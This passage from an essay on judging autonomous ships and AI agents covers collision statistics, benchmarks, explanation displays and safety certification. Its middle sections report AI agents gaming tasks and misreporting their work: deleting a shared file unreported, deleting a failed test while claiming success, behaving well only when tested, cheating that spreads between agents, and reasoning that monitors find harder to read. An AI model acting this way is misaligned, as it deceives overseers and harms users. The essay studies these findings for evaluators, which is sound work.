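The operator may care more about whether her ship will complete the next two hundred crossings without a collision than about the highest collision rate consistent with its record. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, who study software dependability, showed in 1993 that if a system has run for some time without failing and we have no other evidence about it, we should give it only about an even chance of running for as long again without failing.

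A simple version of the argument assumes that before the first crossing, the operator thinks every value of *p* from 0 to 1 equally likely. The probability of a further *m* clean crossings after *n* clean ones is then the average of (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁺ᵐ over all those values, divided by the average of (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The first average is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1) and the second is 1/(*n* + 1), so

*P*(*m* more clean crossings) = (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1)

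After 200 clean crossings, the estimated probability that the next 200 will all be clean is 201/401, or just over 50 per cent. For the next crossing alone, it is 201/202, or about 99.5 per cent. The record is therefore much better evidence about tomorrow's crossing than about the rest of the year. Doubling the record doesn't help if the period being predicted also doubles.

One good objection to a purely statistical test is that we usually know something about a machine before it moves. The assumption of ignorance gives even odds that the ship will collide on more than half its crossings, which nobody who had seen its design would believe. Driverless Future criticizes Kalra and Paddock's report, calling its statistical statements "untenable in this form".

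Suppose the operator's engineers start with only two possibilities, which they consider equally likely: the ship has no fault that would cause a collision, or it has one that causes a collision on one crossing in 1,000. A faulty ship would have an 82 per cent chance of 200 clean crossings, so the record should raise their confidence that the ship is sound only from 50 to 55 per cent. Yet they should now give it a 92 per cent chance of another 200 clean crossings, compared with 91 per cent for the first 200 before it left port.

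Now suppose they had begun 95 per cent confident that the ship was sound, because an independent engineer had examined the software line by line. They would have given it a 99.1 per cent chance of making its first 200 crossings cleanly and, once it had done so, a 99.3 per cent chance of making the next 200 cleanly. In both cases, most of the confidence comes from what they knew beforehand. That confidence is only as good as the examination, so the operator needs to know who did it and how well. It would take a much longer record to show whether the examination was done well.

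Strigini has since defended Kalra and Paddock on the same grounds. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes him as saying that their conclusion is right for anyone whose only evidence is how far a car has driven without an accident. He adds that the calculation assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used", but both usually change before long.

### When the trials are easier than the job

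If 190 of the operator's crossings took place in clear weather and 10 in mist, her record for mist is 10 crossings long, and more clear-weather crossings in July won't extend it. A total also hides differences between places. Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area supplied 89 per cent of Waymo's miles, while Atlanta supplied 8.6 million. At the benchmark rate, human drivers would have had only about two serious crashes over Atlanta's miles, so a clean record there would mean little by itself. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception to the independent study's result. Analysts have also pointed out a wider limit: the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). For her trust to distinguish fog from clear weather, the operator needs a separate count for each.

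Simulation can supply the missing numbers. The ship's manufacturer could run 300,000 simulated encounters in a weekend, in any amount of fog. But the simulated radar echo from a wooden boat depends on the programmers' assumptions, and if those are wrong, the error affects every encounter. A simulated collision in which the ship turns the wrong way is strong evidence of a fault in the steering program, but 300,000 simulated successes may be only weak evidence that the real radar will pick up the boat. The operator can test the simulation by having the manufacturer recreate the nights when the fisherman was out. If the real system missed his boat 40 per cent of the time with salt on the lens and the simulated system misses it 5 per cent of the time, she should ignore the simulated successes.

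When accidents are very rare, people often count milder events, such as near misses, instead. This gives them more data, but the proportion of mild events to severe ones may differ between machines and people. Waymo's cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers but 94 per cent fewer serious ones, so estimating the second figure from the first would have been too pessimistic. Mild events could easily make a system look too safe as well, as with a ship that rarely scrapes a quay but occasionally mistakes a tanker for a cloud bank.

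Developers often measure AI agents (AI models that carry out tasks on a computer) with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 score about the same. In November 2026, Hong tested these two and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work and marked the results by the standard the group expects of its employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of the six models met that standard, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

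An employer choosing between the two by the index would have seen no reason to prefer either. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which describes an earlier round of the tests, gives several reasons why benchmarks differ from work. Benchmark designers tend to choose tasks that are easy to mark, and developers sometimes train models for the benchmark. Real tasks also require a model to find the context itself.

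A single index can also average out differences between skills. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that an earlier pair of models scored 166 and 164 overall, but the higher-scoring model was 3 points behind on software engineering.

The 17-point gap comes from a small set of Epoch's tasks. The October round had only 11, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), so two tasks on which one model got full marks and the other got none would produce a gap of 18 points. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a different set of 206 professional tasks, in fields such as chip design, law and finance. The employer should therefore try both models on a sample of the work she wants done, rather than conclude from the gap that Fable 5.2 is the better worker.

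### Passing without doing the task

Designers want an autonomous ship to avoid boats, but a test can only check a proxy for this, such as the distance between two dots on a screen. An AI agent may find a way to pass the test without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. This makes a record of passes unreliable because the cheats count as successes.

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8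 Flash in 62.8 per cent.

If two agents each passed 95 per cent of their tests, an employer would not know how much of either score came from doing the work rather than cheating. The cheating rates differ too widely for her to correct every score by the same amount. GPT-6.2 Astra also cheated less than Fable 5.2 but did worse on Epoch's tasks, so an employer has to decide which difference matters more for the job.

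Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but its rates come from only 25 scenarios. Repeating a scenario improves the estimate of how a model behaves in that scenario, but doesn't show how it would behave in a new one. Even a model that cheated in none of the 25 might cheat in up to 11 per cent of similar scenarios, by the same reasoning as the rule of three.

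The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its tests of what models can do. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* warns that a model may appear to have an ability when it has only exploited the task. NIST, the American standards institute, describes one way this happens, when an agent solves a problem using information it would not have in the real setting. An autonomous ship would be cheating in this way if it found the test boats by reading the organisers' file of their positions.

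A system may also behave well only when it detects a test. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and fully turned on the pollution controls only during them. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model could learn to distinguish tests from real use without anyone intending it to. Suppose an agent recognises 90 per cent of tests and never cheats in them, but cheats on 20 per cent of the tasks it takes to be real. Testers will measure a cheating rate of 2 per cent, while users will experience a rate of 20 per cent. More tests of the same kind would only make the 2 per cent estimate more precise.

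The remedy is to collect some of the record where the system has no sign that anyone is testing it. The fisherman does this when he goes out on random nights in an ordinary boat. For AI agents, researchers can examine real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real programming sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2 per cent of them. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported that it had converted the tests. Anyone relying on the agent's own summaries would have counted that session as a success.

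### Failures that share a cause

The rule of three needs independent trials, and machines are often less independent than they look. Suppose the operator's company makes its 200 crossings with ten ships, which all sail on the same 20 nights. The ships run the same software and meet the same weather, so if one has an easy night, the others probably do too. Statisticians often allow for this by dividing the number of trials by

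1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of trials in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same group, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always agree. With ten ships a night and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so the 200 crossings count as only about 36 independent ones. The upper bound on the collision rate rises from 1.5 per cent to about 8 per cent. The formula is only a rough guide for rare failures, and the company would struggle to estimate *ρ* from a record with no collisions. Even so, crossings by a fleet of identical ships are weaker evidence than the same number of independent crossings.

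Backups also help less when they fail from the same cause. If a ship has two cameras that each fail one night in ten, and they fail independently, it loses both on one night in a hundred. If salt spray causes nearly all the failures, it will usually cover both lenses, and the ship will lose both on almost one night in ten. Each camera's own record would look the same in both cases.

With AI agents, one failure can cause another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Some agents worked in networks of 256, where each could see what its neighbours had done. Of those with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Catching the cheat did not reliably stop it from spreading, since 34 per cent of agents cheated after seeing an AI reviewer reject a teammate's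 cheat. Agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone mostly did so after they saw a teammate cheat.

A company that tests one agent alone a thousand times does not learn how a thousand agents will behave together. If the first few agents in a network happen to work honestly, the whole network may work honestly that day, and the company might mistake this for a thousand separate successes.

### When an update changes the system

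When manufacturers update software to improve it, they also change the system that produced the record. More than one version of Waymo's software drove its 271 million miles. The ship's record of two hundred crossings may not apply to tonight's voyage either, if the manufacturer replaced part of its collision-avoidance system this morning.

Developers regularly retrain AI systems, so an operator may wonder whether an updated system is still the same one. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, argues that a system remains the same after a change if it still performs the same technical function, must meet the same criteria of trustworthiness, and meets them to a compatible degree. This seems a sensible way to decide what to call the system, but the operator can't use it to decide whether her old record still applies. She would first have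 to know that the updated system was about as trustworthy as the old one, which is what she wanted the record to show.

She could instead treat the updates as trials. Suppose the manufacturer has sent twelve updates and none has caused a serious fault. The 95 per cent upper bound on the chance of a serious fault from the next update is 22 per cent (the rule of three gives 25, but it is rough for so few trials). Thousands of clean crossings between updates would not lower that figure. Trust in the thirteenth update has to come mostly from knowing what the manufacturer changed and how it checked the change.

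Even a small change can be unsafe. The update that made the ship's detection program depend on which other program loaded first could have left the detection program itself unchanged. Replacing one AI model with another is a larger change, even when both come from the same company. Google released Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon within a week of each other in November 2026, and Gray Swan measured cheating rates of 18.6 per cent for the first and 8.0 per cent for the second.

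A manufacturer can reuse part of an old record to test new software. If the ship stored what its cameras and radar received on all two hundred crossings, the manufacturer can feed that data to the new software and count the boats it finds. Any boat that the old version detected and the new one misses needs an explanation before the ship sails. The method works less well for steering, because if the new version turns left where the old one turned right, the stored data can't show what the other vessel would have done next.

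## Judging a system by its explanations and displays

A record describes how a system has done on average. On the night of an update, or in traffic that the record hardly covers, the operator ashore would rather know whether the system's current manoeuvre is a good one. Her screen could show what the system has detected and is about to do, why it chose that manoeuvre, or how confident it is in the choice. Many of the prospective operators whom Schmitz and Braun interviewed wanted such explanations, but that doesn't show that explanations would help them judge the ship better.

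### What each display could reveal

A display of what the system perceives helps the operator only if she can compare it with something else. Suppose the screen shows a ferry to the north and a planned turn to starboard. If the camera shows a wooden boat that the system hasn't plotted, she has found a failure of competence that the plot alone would not have revealed.

Reasons could reveal whose interests the system serves. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, built explanations for a collision-avoidance planner that tries out many changes of course and speed, gives each a cost, and picks the cheapest. The cost of a manoeuvre *τ* in a situation *S* is a sum of penalties:

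*φ*(*S*, *τ*) = Σ *f*(*S*, *τ*)

Each *f* is the penalty for one thing, such as the risk of collision, a breach of the collision rules or a departure from the planned course. The explanation method compares the chosen manoeuvre with an alternative, finds the penalty that the chosen one reduces most, and reports it in terms a navigator uses, such as the distance at closest approach.

Suppose the operator's ship plans to pass close to some fishing boats, and she asks why it doesn't pass further off. The close pass has penalties of 4 for collision risk and 1 for leaving the planned course, a total of 5. The wide pass has penalties of 3 and 6, a total of 9. The close pass scores better only on keeping to the planned course, so the system gives that as its reason. She also learns that the penalties don't cover damage to the fishermen's nets, which she couldn't have learned from a record of two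 hundred crossings without a collision.

But the planner calculates both the manoeuvre and its explanation from the same detections. Jose and colleagues assumed that their simulated system knew exactly where every other vessel was. If the system on a real ship failed to detect a wooden boat, its explanation for steering towards the boat would still look sensible.

A confidence figure could help the operator decide how much to trust the system on a given night. For this to work, the system has to be correct about 70 per cent of the time when it reports 70 per cent confidence, and the figure has to fall when conditions get worse. If nothing on the ship measures salt on the camera lens, the figure may stay high even when salt makes the system less reliable.

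### Navigators in front of the screen

In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 navigators to interpret the display of an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The navigators worked through 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity. The display's four levels of transparency differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions and planned actions, its reasoning and its input data.

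The team had described its designs a year earlier in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*. On a radar-like screen, the basic layer drew the ship's planned track for the next three six-minute steps and marked whether the ship intended to give way. A layer for the system's reasoning coloured the vessel on a collision course red and another relevant vessel orange, and showed where the ship had room to manoeuvre. A layer for the input data labelled every vessel the system had detected and showed the state of its sensors. In the complex situations, obstacles such as a buoy ruled out some of the ship's manoeuvres.

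The navigators' situation awareness improved as the display became more transparent, and their mental workload did not rise. Situation awareness covers what people notice around them, what they take it to mean (comprehension) and what they expect to happen next. The navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display included its reasoning. Complex traffic generally made things harder however much the display showed, but greater transparency cancelled its effect on comprehension.

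Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, calls transparency "an important prerequisite" for safe and effective supervision. The experiment supports a weaker claim, because it tested how well navigators could interpret what the system was doing, not whether they would have stopped it from making a mistake. The traffic situations also left out bad weather and technical failures. A navigator could understand exactly how the system planned to pass three ships without knowing that there was a fourth.

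The finding about workload may not hold for other displays either. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir reviewed 17 articles in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. They found that transparency increased workload in some experiments, in one case apparently because people had more text to read, but reduced it or made no difference in others.

*Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2025) reports simulator experiments with nautical students and licensed navigators. The participants preferred displays that helped them predict what would happen next. However, the added display layers did not improve every level of situation awareness, and the researchers noticed a tendency towards passive decision-making, which is worrying if the operator is meant to step in.

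Jose and colleagues showed their contrastive explanations to four experienced officers. The officers generally liked the explanations but were less sure that they contained enough information to accept or reject a manoeuvre. One officer ignored the explanation in a simple encounter because he could see the reason from the ship's track. Another thought explanations could speed up reactions when several ships were involved. In one encounter with two oncoming vessels, three of the four rejected the system's plan because they wanted to talk to the other ships and agree on a manoeuvre that broke one of the collision rules. The system could not do this, so a better explanation of its plan would not have changed their minds. The study had only four participants and did not measure how well they performed, so it is most useful as a source of ideas for larger studies.

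Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) tested people on wrong advice in *Transparent systems, opaque results*. Psychology students steered a simulated ship away from one other vessel while a program called Caskade recommended which way to turn. The collision rules they had learned favoured turning right. In an earlier study, students had followed Caskade's advice to turn left only 48 per cent of the time. The researchers then added the collision rules to Caskade's calculations and told 72 new students about the change. These students followed correct advice to turn left 61 per cent of the time.

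They also followed wrong advice less often than the students in the earlier study, 68 per cent of the time instead of 85. These changes may not reflect better judgement, because the program had changed along with the instructions and each student met only four wrong recommendations. The new students still hardly distinguished between correct and wrong advice, following 72 per cent of the correct recommendations to turn and 68 per cent of the wrong ones.

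In a second experiment with 56 students, half saw a confidence figure beside each recommendation. The figure made no significant difference to how often students followed Caskade, how safely they steered or how much they said they trusted it. Students who saw the figure followed wrong advice 61 per cent of the time and the others 51 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The confidence figure may have been part of the problem. On the hardest encounters, Caskade was wrong 41 per cent of the time and reported 65 to 69 per cent confidence. On the easiest, it was never wrong and reported 75 to 80 per cent. A 41-point difference in reliability therefore appeared on the screen as a difference in confidence of at most 15 points. The students as a whole still followed Caskade less on the hard encounters, 64 per cent of the time against 81 per cent on the easy ones. They got a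 score after every manoeuvre, which is faster feedback than operators at sea usually get, and Pharmer and colleagues think the students learned from these scores when Caskade was likely to be wrong.

### Explanations and wrong advice

Researchers outside shipping have spent longer studying how people respond to wrong advice. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, describes the result as "persuasion without adding discrimination".

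In the same year, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tried instead to make people think before accepting advice, for instance by asking them to give their own answer first. People accepted wrong advice less often but had to put in more effort, and they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most.

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed in 2023 that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit. According to the summary of this line of work in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), explanations prevent blind acceptance only if they make checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting. Vasconcelos's team used mazes in their experiments, where anyone can check a highlighted route to the exit by looking for walls across it. The operator can check "there is a ferry two miles to the north" almost as easily by looking at the radar, but to check "the wide pass has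 a total cost of 9" she would have to redo the planner's work.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI model that was right about 75 per cent of them. One group saw only the model's overall verdict. Other groups also saw an explanation, the model's separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications, or both.

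Explanations raised the acceptance of correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent but did not help people catch mistakes. Participants rejected 40.0 per cent of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Decisions improved only because people agreed more often with a model that was usually right. Participants who saw everything made the right decision 66.9 per cent of the time, compared with 61.8 per cent for those who saw only the verdict. Accepting every verdict would have made them right 75 per cent of the time.

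The separate verdicts did some harm. When the verdicts from the photographs and the specifications agreed, people who could see this accepted more of the correct advice (80.0 per cent instead of 70.8) but rejected less of the wrong advice (25.0 per cent instead of 37.5). They seem to have treated agreement as confirmation, but it was no evidence that the advice was correct, because Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the model was right equally often whether or not its two verdicts agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. The operator could be misled in the same way if one program interpreted both the radar and the camera and her screen showed that the two agreed.

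A display that improves decisions on average may be enough for someone buying a used car, but it isn't enough for the operator of an autonomous ship. If the ship's manoeuvres are right 999 times in 1,000, an operator who approves all of them makes the right decision 99.9 per cent of the time but never prevents an accident. A company choosing a display for her should measure how many wrong manoeuvres she stops and how many right ones she interrupts.

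Results conflict on whether transparency helps overall. Pharmer and colleagues cite a 2023 meta-analysis in which it greatly improved accuracy. Mishra and colleagues cite another in which explanations added no benefit beyond that of seeing the AI's prediction. One possible reason for the difference is that the first included displays of the raw data behind the advice, which people can judge for themselves. *Show me the evidence* (2026) similarly distinguishes remedies that get people to consider the evidence from remedies that help them understand the system. For the operator, the evidence would be the camera picture and the radar echo. The experiments so far give her more reason to ask for those than for an account of the planner's reasoning.

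### Reasons that someone can test

Some explanations give people something to check. Lumbroso reports two such findings. In 2023, Valerie Chen and colleagues found that explanations based on examples improved decisions, while displays that scored the importance of each input did not. In 2025, Kim and colleagues found that explanations from language models made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but people judged better when they had a source to look up or could spot an inconsistency in the explanation.

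Lumbroso proposes that an AI agent should state, with every important choice, the condition under which it would have chosen differently. Suppose an agent combining two versions of a program reports that it kept the newer one. The report may be true, or it may just be a way to get approval. If the agent adds that the older version still referred to a part of the program that no longer exists, a supervisor can check the older version. Someone who reads the agent's record should also be able to predict what it would do if the situation changed.

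An engineer could apply this test to the ship. If the logged reason for a turn is that a ferry would have passed within half a mile, she can recreate the encounter in a simulator, move the ferry two miles away, and see whether the ship still turns. Any system can print a plausible reason, so plausibility is as weak a sign of quality as a handsome control screen. A system that printed reasons unrelated to its choices would usually fail the engineer's test. Lumbroso illustrates the proposal mainly with his own projects, which he does not present as controlled evidence, so we don't yet know how much the proposal would help supervisors in general.

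Many AI agents write out their reasoning before they act. The model produces this text in the same way as its other text, so it may not show why the agent acts as it does. In the incident with Claude Mythos 5, a monitoring system flagged far fewer of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only the actions. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports results from the institute's tests that make visible reasoning a weaker guide to what models do. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) partly explains why. As initial training improves, models can solve more problems without writing down the steps, and later training can make them better at controlling what the written steps contain. OpenAI expects monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as models become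 more capable. A company that relies on a coding agent should therefore compare the agent's reasoning with the files it changed, and give more weight to the files.

### Whether anyone needs an explanation

If explanations do so little to help people catch mistakes, perhaps operators can do without them. In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended a view that would allow this. They were writing about computer simulations, whose calculations are often too long and complicated for anyone to follow. Their view, *computational reliabilism*, is that a scientist is justified in believing a simulation's result if a reliable process produced it, even if she can't see how. Birgit's employer relies on her unease about the engine for much the same reason.

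The scientist still needs grounds for calling the process reliable, and Durán and Formanek list four: checks that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match the world, tests of whether a result holds when the assumptions change, the history of similar simulations, and expert knowledge. None of these requires anyone to follow the calculation step by step.

Durán and Karin Jongsma applied the view to medicine in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). They argue that making an algorithm transparent does not settle whether to trust it. If a second program explains a diagnosis, the doctor has to ask whether that program is reliable. In their view, she may be justified in believing that a patient has a tumour and still have to decide with the patient whether to operate, rather than simply follow the algorithm's recommendation.

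Critics ask how a doctor can recognise the patient for whom a reliable algorithm is wrong. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a case from the 1990s in which researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. A neural network was the most accurate. But another model, which people could read, had learned from the same data that patients with asthma were at lower risk. These patients had died less often because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The researchers decided against using the neural network because it had probably learned the same pattern and nobody could read it to check.

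A reliabilist can answer that the network was never reliable for the job, because the hospitals planned to change the treatment that had kept those patients alive. This is true, but the researchers found out by reading a model, and the accuracy figures didn't show it. The case supports giving explanations to people who have weeks to study them before anyone relies on the system. It doesn't show that a doctor with ten minutes per patient would have noticed the problem, and the experiments on wrong advice suggest that she might not have.

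The pneumonia case also raises an old problem for reliabilism, which Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed in 1998. Every result comes from a process that we can describe more broadly or more narrowly, and its reliability depends on which description we choose. Suppose the operator's ship has made a safe manoeuvre in 9,990 of 10,000 encounters, and that 8 of the 10 failures happened in the 50 encounters with a tug towing a barge. Its success rate is 99.9 per cent over all encounters but only 84 per cent with tugs towing barges. If there is such a tug ahead tonight, she needs the second figure. She can use it only if somebody counted those encounters separately and she recognises the tug.

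Andrew Smart and colleagues make a different objection in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (2020). They accept that people already treat machine learning much as reliabilists recommend, but argue that reliability alone can't justify using a system to make moral decisions, and that human processes around the system are also needed. If the ship runs down a fishing boat, the boat's crew will want to know why it happened, and the ship's excellent record on other nights won't explain it.

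Computational reliabilism does seem right, though, that an operator can be justified in believing the next manoeuvre is safe without knowing how the planner weighs its penalties. She does need a way to notice when an encounter differs from those in the system's record, and a display of what the system has detected can provide one. If a tug is towing a barge ahead, the screen might show two separate vessels half a mile apart and a planned track that runs between them. The camera picture shows three white lights in a vertical line on the leading vessel, which at sea means that it is towing something on a long cable. The operator can then tell that the planned track crosses the cable, and take over before the ship reaches it.

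## Judging a system by the word of its makers and certifiers

The operator ashore could tell from three white lights that a tug was towing something, but much of what matters about her own ship never appears on a screen. She can't examine its software line by line or wait 27 years for enough encounters to show that it meets her specification, so she has to depend on other people's word. The manufacturer tested the collision-avoidance system. A classification society, a private organisation that writes technical rules for ships and checks that they comply, approved it. The flag state, the country that registered the ship, accepted the approval, and her employer bought the ship partly for that reason.

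### What each link has to add

Trust isn't transitive, so she can't trust the ship simply because each of these organisations trusts the one before it. She needs reason to think that if the ship had been worse, at least one of them would have refused to approve it or would have warned her. Her trust can then track the ship's trustworthiness through them, even if she never tests the ship herself.

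Each organisation has to be competent at the particular thing it vouches for. A society that has inspected hulls for a century may have hired its first machine learning specialist last year, yet it approves both the hull and the detection software under the same name.

The organisations also have to be independent enough of one another. Suppose the manufacturer, the society and the flag state would each miss one in five dangerous systems when running their own tests. If all three run tests and their mistakes are unrelated, fewer than one dangerous system in 100 gets past all of them. But if the society only reads the manufacturer's report and the flag state only reads the society's certificate, 20 in 100 get through with the same three signatures. Some dependence is unavoidable, since the manufacturer's engineers know the system best, but someone who would not lose by refusing approval has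 to examine the evidence directly.

People also pass on approvals more reliably than the limits attached to them. Suppose the manufacturer writes that it never tested the system in visibility below two miles. That warning has to go through four handovers, from manufacturer to classification society, flag state, shipowner and operator. If each handover loses it one time in ten, it reaches the operator only about 66 per cent of the time, though she always hears that the ship is approved.

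### Claim, argument and evidence

Engineers often write a *safety case* so that other people can check their reasoning. It makes a claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions, presents evidence, and gives an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. The argument usually breaks the main claim into smaller ones. For the operator's ship, the main claim might be that it keeps at least one nautical mile from other vessels in open water under the conditions in her specification. The smaller claims and their evidence might be:

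- The system detects vessels early enough, including wooden boats (night trials with real boats).
- It then chooses a manoeuvre that keeps clear (simulated encounters and an engineer's review of the planner).
- The ship carries out the manoeuvre (sea trials).
- If conditions move outside the specification, the system notices and responds safely (tests in which engineers spray salt water on the lens).

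A critic can now say exactly what she disputes. She might doubt the simulated encounters because the programmers guessed how a wooden boat looks on radar. Or she might accept all the evidence but reject the argument because none of the four claims covers software that the manufacturer updates after the trials.

Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, describe two guides to this kind of work. UL 4600 covers safety cases for fully automated vehicles. AMLAS builds safety assurance into the development of machine-learning components, but only those that finish learning before use, so it would not cover a ship that kept learning at sea. Chance and colleagues also point out that most standards assume engineers can state a system's requirements completely before it starts work. They suggest combining evidence from several methods and continuing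 to check systems in operation.

A safety case can fail if the people writing it already believe the conclusion. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had already drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the safety case had missed the danger that probably caused the fire. Those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than thirty years, so they treated the work as paperwork, and QinetiQ endorsed it without checking it properly. An operator who receives a safety case should therefore ask who tried to prove it wrong and what they found.

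### What a classification society checks

A classification society's surveyors review a ship's drawings, inspect its steel and machinery at the yard, attend its sea trials and return at fixed intervals while it is in service. Many flag states also authorise these societies to issue the certificates that the law requires, so a single surveyor's visit may lead to both the society's approval and the flag state's.

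Surveyors have more to check on an autonomous ship. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* calls for a first survey with complete inspection and testing of the autonomous functions and of the connection to any control centre on shore. At annual and intermediate surveys, the surveyor tests the functions again as appropriate and inspects their operating records. The code also calls for an additional survey after major repairs or modifications.

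Shipowners and yards pay classification societies and can take their business elsewhere, which gives a society some reason to be lenient. It also has reasons to be strict. Its reputation suffers if the ships it approves keep sinking, and courts can hold it partly responsible for the damage, as French courts did with the Italian society RINA over the oil spilled when the tanker *Erika* broke up off Brittany in 1999.

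DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) explains that auditors from the International Maritime Organization (IMO) check classification societies' construction rules for bulk carriers and oil tankers against the IMO's own goals. In the latest round, the rules of all twelve members of the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), including DNV's, passed. This is good evidence of how well the societies write construction rules for these ships, but much weaker evidence of whether they can judge collision-avoidance software.

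The kind of approval matters too. DNV gave the submarine MUM an approval in principle, which is a judgement on an early-stage design. An operator who took it as evidence that the finished submarine would return from under the ice would be trusting DNV on something it had not yet examined.

### The MASS Code

The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the Code in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. It is voluntary for now, so that governments can try it out. It covers cargo ships under SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, and the shore centres that control them, where the flag state considers other rules impracticable or insufficient. It excludes warships, high-speed cargo craft and government ships on non-commercial service. A fully crewed ship can fall under the Code if an autonomous or remote system has taken over some of the crew's functions. The operator's ship qualifies, but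 MUM does not, because it is a submarine.

IMO asks for the level of safety, security and environmental protection "expected of a conventional ship", but the Code does not quantify that level. The company seeking approval agrees detailed criteria with the flag state, based on the Code's goals and a risk assessment. This allows for very different ships, but two flag states can accept different evidence for the same design. Conventional ships also vary widely in safety, so the result depends on which ones are used for comparison, much as Waymo's results depend on which human drivers it chooses.

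Approval has five steps: preliminary design, approval of that design, testing, final approval and operation. The company has to describe how it will use the ship, which tasks fall to people and which to machines, where the ship departs from existing rules, and how it will test that the ship works. The tests should include unexpected inputs and system faults. Simulation can supply part of the evidence but should not replace full-scale trials. A flag state can issue a provisional certificate that lets a ship start work during testing, for a limited time and area.

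The Code treats operating conditions much as the second item in the operator's specification does. Each autonomous system has an *operational design domain*, the range of conditions in which it can work as intended, and the whole ship has an *operational envelope*. Suppose the collision-avoidance system's domain requires a clean camera lens, and salt builds up on it. If the ship can still sail safely within its envelope, perhaps by using a second camera, it is in a *degraded state*. If it can't, it should enter a *fallback state* that its designers defined and assessed in advance, such as slowing down and holding a steady course. A contingency plan covers cases where the fallback isn't enough.

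All this depends on the ship detecting the salt. The IMO says a system should be able to detect whether it is within its domain, but leaves the method to engineers. In *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice*, Liam Talbot of IMarEST, the marine engineers' institute, calls this possibly the most complex part of the Code. He asks how a vessel would detect that it was approaching its limits and what evidence would show that its fallback was safe. He wants engineers to trace each requirement to the functions that meet it, the evidence for them, and the people responsible for providing and accepting that evidence. Otherwise, he warns, each classification society, supplier and regulator may interpret the Code in its own way.

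Under the Code, the ship's safety certificate does come with a record of its environmental, geographical and operational limitations and its fallback states. The shore centre should hold a copy, so the operator could look up the minimum visibility herself.

But she may not be able to find out which software the surveyor tested. IACS's *Comments of substance on document MSC 111/5/6* (2026) asked for the records to show the certified version and the point at which a new version would need another check. The final forms have no field for this, only for the date of any major modification. The Code calls for an additional survey after updates that may affect a software system's compatibility, security or stability, but somebody has to decide which updates those are. If the manufacturer decides that this morning's update is minor, the classification society may never examine it.

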